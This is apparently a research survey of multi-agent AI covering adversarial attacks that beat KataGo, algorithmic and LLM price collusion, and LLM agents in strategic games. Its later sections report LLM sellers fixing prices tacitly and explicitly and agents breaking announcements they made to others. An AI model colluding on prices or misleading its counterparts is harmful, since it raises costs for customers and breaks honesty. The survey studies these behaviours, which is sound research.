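They then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's win rates against the unpatched program. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a deeper search before each move.

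| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player, and almost any regular amateur can beat it.

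The weakness extends to other networks. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, including some in which he gave the bot nine free stones, normally a decisive advantage. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

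### Three attempts to defend KataGo

People can learn to anticipate the ring attack, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a superhuman program could too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games began from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and the resulting networks held up well against the original adversary. The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third defence was a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board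 and might therefore have trouble with large rings, so they trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

The table gives the results against new or adapted adversaries. The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
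|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
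| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing, which brings a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. Almost all of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer also said this in a comment on *Beyond the board: exploring AI robustness through Go*, and doubted that the particular variant an adversary happens to find means much.

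The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had already faced, and the separately trained attacker had little success against deeper search. But that attacker still won most games at 512 visits, well above the level at which KataGo is superhuman, despite being trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. KataGo had trained on many rings but still hadn't learned a general rule for recognising when one was in danger.

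The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation because all the vulnerable programs were trained with it. This is an argument by elimination, and a direct test would require an equally strong Go program trained by another method, such as PSRO or the algorithm behind DeepNash.

### How a strong player can remain easy to exploit

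A player's rating depends on its results against the opponents it usually meets, so a highly rated player can still have a serious weakness. For example, a program might play perfectly except in one kind of position, which comes up once in 10,000 ordinary games. It would lose at most 0.01% of those games because of this flaw, so the flaw would hardly affect its rating. But an opponent that could steer every game into that position would win nearly all of them.

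Self-play tends to leave such flaws in place because it trains an agent on the positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side tries to exploit large rings, the network gets little practice in judging them. Better play in familiar positions doesn't solve this, and may make unusual positions rarer in training. KataGo lost because it misjudged positions, whereas Littman's soccer agent lost to its challenger because it couldn't randomise its actions. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play doesn't need to be random.

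The guarantee that self-play approaches an equilibrium also requires learners with low regret. A learner that never tries the moves leading to a winning ring attack can have high regret that doesn't show up in training. A separate adversary helps because it starts with a different policy and is rewarded for beating one particular opponent. AlphaStar's exploiters served the same purpose during training.

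Training against more varied opponents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods in a two-player game and finds that league and PSRO training made policies harder to exploit than single-player training did. A newly trained exploiter still learned to beat the policies from every method more than half the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other, but their results differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run for each defending agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

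More elaborate game-theoretic algorithms aren't necessarily harder to exploit either. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability in five large games across 7,000 training runs. Methods based on CFR, on best responses to past policies and on the idea behind PSRO didn't outperform ordinary policy gradients. Exploitability can't be calculated exactly in a game as large as Go. Training an adversary gives only a lower limit on it, because a stronger adversary may exist. Researchers are also looking for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for situations in which an agent makes mistakes, without training an adversary.

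All of the attacks on robots and Go programs relied on a victim that stayed the same while the adversary trained. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that later training can't introduce new faults. But a frozen model, including an LLM agent whose weights don't change, is also a fixed target that other learners can be trained to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while it is in use, but then people would no longer be relying on the version that developers tested.

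## Price-setting algorithms in simulations and in real markets

Sellers who compete on price face a social dilemma. Each can gain customers by undercutting the others, but if they all do, they all earn less. If they cooperate instead, customers pay more. Researchers have studied game-trained agents, LLM agents and firms' own pricing software in this setting, so the three can be compared unusually directly.

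Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. Software that learned to collude tacitly could therefore raise prices without clearly breaking the law.

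### The pricing game

Calvano and colleagues set up a simulated market that many later experiments have reused. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Customers buy one of the two products or neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] / ( exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] + exp[(2 − p₂)/0.25] + 1 ).

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how much they differ, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

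If the firms played only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and each firm would earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. If the firms could choose only between these two prices, the formula gives the following profits (the row firm's first):

| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
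| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative move. If a firm can choose any price, its best reply to a rival's price of 1.92 is about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 for one period.

The usual measure of collusion is the profit gain,

Δ = (π − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223),

where π is the average profit per firm. It is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 (or 100%) at the monopoly outcome. If each firm earns 0.320, for example, the profit gain is 85%. The index describes only the outcome, so it can't show why prices are high.

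### How Q-learners came to hold high prices

Each firm in Calvano and colleagues' simulation used Q-learning and could choose among 15 prices. The agent remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation, 3,375 estimates in all. After charging price a in situation s, it updated a single one of them:

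Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the prices a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The agent usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked one at random. In the main experiment, the probability of a random choice started at 100% and fell slowly, to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

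Over 1,000 runs, the average profit gain was 85%. It stayed between about 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Adding competitors reduced collusion but didn't end it. The average profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers let the agents' policies settle, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the punishment made the cut unprofitable. When the forced cut was small, both agents then charged even less than the forced price. This makes sense as punishment, whereas a system that simply drifted back to its resting point wouldn't lower prices further.

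Two further tests support this reading. When the agents had no memory, and so couldn't punish each other, their profit gains were modest. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%. Most of that remaining gain could be due to the grid of 15 prices, which didn't include the exact competitive price. Unexpectedly, the gain rose a little when the discount factor fell further, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

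The settled policies were also hard to exploit. Because the game is small, the researchers could calculate each agent's best response exactly. On average, switching to it would have raised an agent's profit by only 0.2%.

### Slow learning

With medium settings, training took an average of 850,000 periods. The researchers counted a policy as settled once it had not changed for 100,000 periods. A firm that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years to train this way, and few firms would accept partly random prices for that long.

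Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their software in simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing agents that had each trained with a different partner. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the agents had learned was specific to their old partners, like the private conventions of agents trained together in Hanabi. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original time. This supports the idea of training in simulation, although a tenth of 850,000 five-minute periods is still about ten months. They also mention faster learning algorithms and financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days, but they tested neither.

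### High prices without punishment

A more basic objection is that prices can stay high because the agents have failed to learn. Suppose an agent without memory once tried the low price while its rival was also charging it, and recorded a profit of 0.22. Both agents now charge the high price and earn 0.34. Undercutting would earn 0.37, but the agent's estimate for the low price is still 0.22, and it updates that estimate only when it tries the low price again. If exploration has nearly stopped, it may never learn that undercutting is more profitable. Neither agent is deterring the other, and a slightly better learner would start to undercut.

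Several economists have produced high prices in roughly this way. In *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns from counterfactual profits, which are the profits other prices would have earned. An agent that does so would correct the 0.22 immediately. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the result depends on how the agents explore. Those agents explored mechanically, whereas agents that try prices at random learn full collusion, including punishment.

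The results from forced price cuts and from agents without memory are good evidence that punishment sustained most of the profit gain in the original experiment. They don't show that other algorithms would learn to punish, and recent results suggest that many don't. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination for 10 million periods. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer. One of the algorithms, UCB, favours prices it has seldom tried. Twenty of the 21 pairings without UCB ended at competitive prices, as did five of the seven with it. When UCB played itself, however, prices stayed near the maximum.

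UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't react to the rival's last price, so its high prices can't depend on punishment. One possible explanation is that two copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, so they never learn what undercutting would earn. The simplest version of the proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners can reach cooperation used the same kind of synchrony. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, moved towards competitive prices even when the products differed. The tendency to collude therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings, and a finding about Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to the software a firm has bought.

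### Petrol stations in Germany

Firms seldom reveal which pricing software they use or when they installed it. In *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu therefore inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the pricing software but not when only one had. If the software raised margins only by estimating demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. This suggests that the gain came from how the two programs interacted, as it would under tacit collusion.

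But the study can't prove that the programs colluded. Some of the stations it counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons. Owners also chose whether and when to adopt, so places where both stations adopted may have differed from others in ways that also affected margins. Price data also can't show whether a program had learned to punish undercutting, followed a rule someone wrote, or simply reacted faster. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices rise for all sellers when one can change its prices faster than the others. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the software, so they could force a price cut and watch the response.

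### Language models as sellers

LLM agents don't need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or retaliation, explain how demand worked, or say that the competitor was a computer.

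Prices and profits ended well above the competitive level, but how far above depended on the wording of the prompt. One version added an instruction not to do anything that undermines profitability. Another encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each version, the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 55%. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would sell more, the agents said yes every time, so the second prompt's information about undercutting doesn't explain the difference.

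A third prompt, based on the second, told the agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. This made almost no difference to the average price, which was 1.685, compared with 1.689 for the second prompt. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. The comparison with Q-learners isn't exact, because the prompt didn't specify how much to discount future profit, and mild impatience wouldn't have ended collusion among Q-learners either.

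A newer model showed the same tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Average profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, lower than with GPT-4.

### What the agents' notes reveal about motives

Fish and colleagues also examined the plans the GPT-4 agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039 across 3,024 tests, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

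The two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, so erasing the notes can't be the whole explanation. The written plans do influence prices, though the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The tests don't show where the aversion to price wars came from. It could come from business writing in the training data, and Fish and colleagues suggest that papers and court documents about collusion may contribute.

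The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker than it is for the Q-learners. With the first prompt, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was on average about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the second prompt, it was about 0.002 lower. If this were the agents' whole reaction, undercutting would be profitable. According to the estimates for the first prompt, an agent that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there would eventually lower its rival's price by only about 0.05, and would earn about 0.39 per period instead of 0.34. These estimates describe ordinary price movements, so the agents might react more strongly to a large cut. Even if they would not have retaliated, the agents may have kept prices high because they expected retaliation.

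### Agents that choose quantities

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which two agents based on Gemini Pro chose quantities x₁ and x₂, and agent 1 earned x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). In the Nash equilibrium both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1, which is the most they can earn when they produce equal amounts.

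Both agents started with an output of 5. In round 2, agent 1 cut its output to 4, which reduced its own profit to 24 and raised agent 2's to 30. Agent 1 then cut its output to 3.75, agent 2 followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. When the researchers made agent 2 produce more in round 6, agent 1 raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after agent 2 had cut back. Near the end of the game, one agent began to defect, and in the last round it played its best response.

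This looks like a fast version of what the Q-learners did, including the punishment, but the prompts may have helped produce it. Yao and colleagues print a prompt for their other game, in which agents bid for a shared resource. It describes the benefit of cooperating and includes advice to signal intentions, match low bids and punish exploitation. When agents in both games were told simply to maximise profit over many rounds, they changed their actions only slowly. Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total of the others' actions behaved erratically, even though that total was enough to calculate their profits.

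### When sellers can talk

Anthropic's report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate through a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

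The LLM agents fixed prices openly rather than colluding tacitly. Unlike the self-interested agents in Cao and colleagues' negotiation experiments, which ignored each other's messages, they began with a shared language that already included the idea of a price floor.

The agents had no direct channel, but they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because competing sellers of similar goods with equal costs may also charge the same price. How far the prices were above wholesale cost matters more, and the report gives no profits or number of runs.

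Firms' agents can also divide a market between them. Lee reports that Lin and colleagues (2024) found that when two LLM firms sold the same two products, each firm withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply, without communicating. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for ways to prevent this in the same setting. According to Lee, external enforcement reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

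### Markets with different kinds of agent

In most of these experiments, every seller runs the same model, which might make it easier for each to predict the others. Lee tested this with inexpensive models from four companies, in a four-firm version of Calvano and colleagues' market. When all four firms used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Claude and 72% for Gemini, but only 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT agents made no gain, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

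Mixing models didn't reduce collusion by itself. Markets that included Gemini, which tended to open with the highest price, were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models. But Gemini agents earned less than Claude and DeepSeek agents in mixed markets, because the Claude and DeepSeek agents charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. In Fish and colleagues' mixed pairs, agents on the second prompt also charged less than those on the first and earned more. The agent that keeps prices high therefore doesn't always benefit most, which could complicate decisions about who is liable.

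Bichler and colleagues also placed LLM agents in markets with standard learning algorithms. The LLM agents earned more than the slow learners, mainly by undercutting them while the slow learners were still exploring high prices. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what every price would have earned. The LLM agents therefore seem to do well because they adapt quickly, rather than because they find strategies the algorithms can't. The seven standard algorithms didn't include Q-learners that remember past prices, so the results don't show how an LLM agent would do against the Q-learners that learned to punish.

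The same study found that how a firm deploys a model can matter as much as which model it uses. When LLM agents chose a new price every period and saw the full record of both sellers' prices, they kept prices high when playing one another, even with identical products. Agents that instead set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 periods, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices.

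### Long training and prior knowledge

The table compares results from the same basic market. The gains for Fish and colleagues' agents are calculated from the profits reported in the study.

| Sellers | Firms | Periods | Profit gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 2 | Hundreds of thousands or more | 85% | Calvano and colleagues |
| Q-learners | 4 | Hundreds of thousands or more | 56% | Calvano and colleagues |
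| GPT-4, first prompt | 2 | 300 | Near 100% | Fish and colleagues |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 2 | 300 | 55% | Fish and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, first prompt | 2 | 300 | 43% | Fish and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 200 | 79% | Lee |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 200 | 24% | Lee |

Q-learners and LLM agents achieved overlapping profit gains in different ways. A Q-learner starts with no information about how its rival might retaliate, so it has to undercut many times, in many situations, before its estimates include the cost of the price war that follows. An LLM agent can write about price wars in its first round. Its general knowledge replaces most of the trial and error, and the record of recent prices supplies the remaining information it needs.

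This removes the strongest practical objection to the Q-learning results, that no firm would wait years for its algorithm to learn. It also makes coordination easier between agents that have not interacted before. Q-learners lost most of their profit gain when paired with a new partner, because each pair had arrived at its own prices and punishments by chance. LLM agents start every run with no shared history and still reach high prices, sometimes with models from other companies, presumably because they have learned similar ideas about pricing from similar text.

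But the LLM results are less well understood. In the Q-learning experiments, researchers could look up what an agent would do in all 225 situations. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. With an LLM agent, a test would cover only one combination of model, prompt, memory and price display, and changing a sentence in the prompt could change the result.

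## Off-the-shelf language models in laboratory games

The LLM agents in the pricing experiments had never trained in the markets where they sold. Researchers have tested off-the-shelf models in many other games in the same way. They give a model the rules, payoffs and record of earlier rounds as text, ask for a move, and repeat this until they have enough choices to analyse. These experiments are quick because they require no training. Their main weakness is that the model's training data probably included descriptions of the game.

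### Two players, two moves

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models of its time play short repeated games. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can protect itself by defecting. After a single defection by its co-player, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. This made it hard to exploit, but one accidental defection could end cooperation permanently.

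The models did worse when they had to coordinate. In battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose they earn 3 and 2 if they meet where the first player prefers, 2 and 3 if they meet where the second prefers, and nothing if they miss each other. If they alternate between the two places, each averages 2.5 per round. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred place, even when its co-player alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it seems to have had the information it needed but not used it.

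Some models newer than GPT-4 also coordinate badly. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five agents that could announce their choices before acting. In one game, each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own effort. Everyone earns 5 if all choose 5, but an agent that chooses 5 loses 10 if another chooses 0. Claude Opus 4.6 agents chose 5 in every round, while Llama 4 Maverick agents averaged 2.44 and GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.62.

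In another game, agents decided whether to go to a bar. Each agent that went earned 10 if at most two went and lost 5 if more did, while those that stayed home earned nothing. GPT-5.2 agents averaged −0.88, which is worse than if they had all stayed home.

### Tournaments and the problem of famous games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered LLM agents in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two LLM agents. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played all the others. Strategies that scored above average received more copies in the next phase, and those below average received fewer.

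The researchers told the LLM agents how likely each match was to end after any given round. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Cooperation could therefore be worthwhile when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, but not when it was 75%.

The LLM agents almost always survived, but their strategies differed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative players and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, which badly hurt their results. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI agent. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection, and it outperformed OpenAI's model when the two met.

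These styles may not tell us much about the companies' other models. Payne and Alloui-Cros used small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In the core experiment, they ran each combination of model generation and ending probability only once.

The models could play such a famous game well just by repeating what they had read about it. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that nobody had written about matches between these particular agents, and that random players and uncertain endings made it hard to recall a correct answer. In many of the almost 32,000 explanations they collected, the models discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the co-player seemed to be using.

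This reply rules out simple recitation, but the models could still be relying on their training data. The same literature explains how the chance of another round should affect play and how to recognise tit-for-tat from its moves. A model could apply that advice to a match nobody has described, though this wouldn't explain its play in a game for which no such advice exists.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on a complete space of games instead of a few famous ones, and compares their choices with economic theory and with those of human subjects. Where theory prescribed an action, the models chose it 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, which is far more often than chance. They probably couldn't have done this just by recognising a few well-known games.

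### The same game in different words

A payoff-maximising player should make the same choice however the game is described, but LLM agents often don't. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, presented a one-off prisoner's dilemma as a story about friends sharing something. GPT-4 gave the lack of any later chance to repair the friendship as a reason to cooperate, whereas in game theory the lack of future rounds is a reason to defect. GPT-4's answer is sensible if the friendship matters beyond the stated payoffs, but it means the model was responding to the story as well as the payoffs.

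In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10. This changed how the models played, even though it doesn't affect which policy earns the most. Playing in Vietnamese instead of English also changed their play, sometimes by as much as the difference between models. The study's payoff table and its description are inconsistent about which option is cooperative, so the study is better evidence that play changed than of the direction of the change.

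In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the same instruction to be "rational" made some models more cooperative and others less. One possible reason is that the word has several meanings in the training text. It can suggest defecting, because defection is the best response, or cooperating, because mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. A developer can't assume that a prompt that makes one model more cooperative will do the same for another.

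The models' behaviour is still partly predictable. After observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, Za and colleagues could account for about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones (an average R² of 0.51).

Asking a model what it would do seems to predict its behaviour much less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that, across nine evaluations, models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost uncorrelated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about what capable AI agents in general would do predicted their behaviour just as well. The two studies used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that testing a model in the game is better than relying on its description of itself.

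### Playing against a copy

Many systems run several agents on the same model, so it matters how a model behaves when it believes it is facing itself. Models can cooperate more in this situation. Za and colleagues tested whether this happens because the other player is a copy or because the model expects it to choose alike. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves.

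The correlation might matter because it can make cooperation look better than defection, even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability s. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its expected payoff is 3s if it cooperates and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s if it defects. Cooperation looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice has no effect on the copy, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The experiment doesn't settle this dispute, and the models may not be following either theory explicitly.

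If agents cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does, cooperation between copies could break down when the copies have different prompts or histories. A stranger could also gain by persuading an agent that the two of them think alike and then defecting.

### Fisheries and public funds

In a group, agents also have to predict the effects of their combined choices. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents share a resource, such as a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

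If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons, only 40 are left, and these grow to 80. Another catch of the same size leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, too few for a third catch.

All but the strongest models failed to manage the resource sustainably, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other. Piatti and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents that didn't work out how their choices would affect the group over time. Telling the agents in the prompt what would happen if everyone took the same amount improved the results considerably.

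In 2025, Curvo and colleagues replicated the simulation, extended it to other languages and more models, and again found that large models did better than small ones. The game-trained agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard also destroyed a resource they depended on, but adding a sentence to a prompt couldn't have helped them.

A model that understands the consequences of its choices may still decide not to cooperate. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents play a public goods game, in which everyone can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. The agents could also spend their own money to reward or punish one another. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had great difficulty cooperating, while some models without this training kept contributions high. A likely reason is that a player that cares only about its own payoff does best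 by free-riding, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to work this out.

Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect, though. In Shi and colleagues' version, each of five agents had 5 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 before dividing it equally. Each token contributed therefore added half a token to the group's total earnings, so the average contribution can be calculated from the average payoff. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both recent models that can reason before they answer. GPT-5.2 agents contributed about 1 token each in the second round and almost nothing by the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents started at zero and reached about 2.1.

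### Hundreds of agents

Asking a model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models to write whole strategies. A model describes a strategy in words, then turns it into a short program that plays the game. Developers can read and test the program before they use it. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had used complete strategies in the two-player prisoner's dilemma and found that the prompt's format affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

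The new study used three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first, and half asked for a selfish one. The models produced 9,216 strategies for three games: a public goods game, a game in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that can run out.

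Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to see which strategies would spread. Each user had an agent based on one of the models and one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, users compared their agent's earnings with those of another user's agent, chosen at random, and were more likely to copy its model and attitude if it had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

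| Game | Group size | Users with group-minded agents | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Preventing a disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In small groups, chance sometimes brings several group-minded agents together. They earn a lot, and other users copy them. This rarely happens in groups of 64, which almost always contain many selfish agents.

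Group size also changed the incentives. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 2/n in a group of n. The return is 0.50 points in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.50 to about 0.97 points. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of group size. Larger groups and weaker incentives may still go together in practice, because in many large systems each user's restraint makes very little difference to that user.

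The simulation shows which instructions spread when users copy what succeeds, not how selfish the models are by default. The models also followed the same instruction differently. In the public goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups using only GPT's came close to the worst possible result. The agents couldn't talk or tell one another apart, so they couldn't build reputations or punish a particular free-rider. Giving them any of these abilities might change the outcome.

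### Announcements that agents don't keep

The agents in Shi and colleagues' games could talk, so the researchers could measure how often the agents did what they had announced. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan with the action it intended and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements one after another before each chose its real action. Afterwards, each agent saw what the others had done and rated how far to trust them. The researchers ran each ten-round experiment 20 times.

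The table shows how often agents in groups of five copies broke their announcements.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Going to the bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering for a task | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Matching the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

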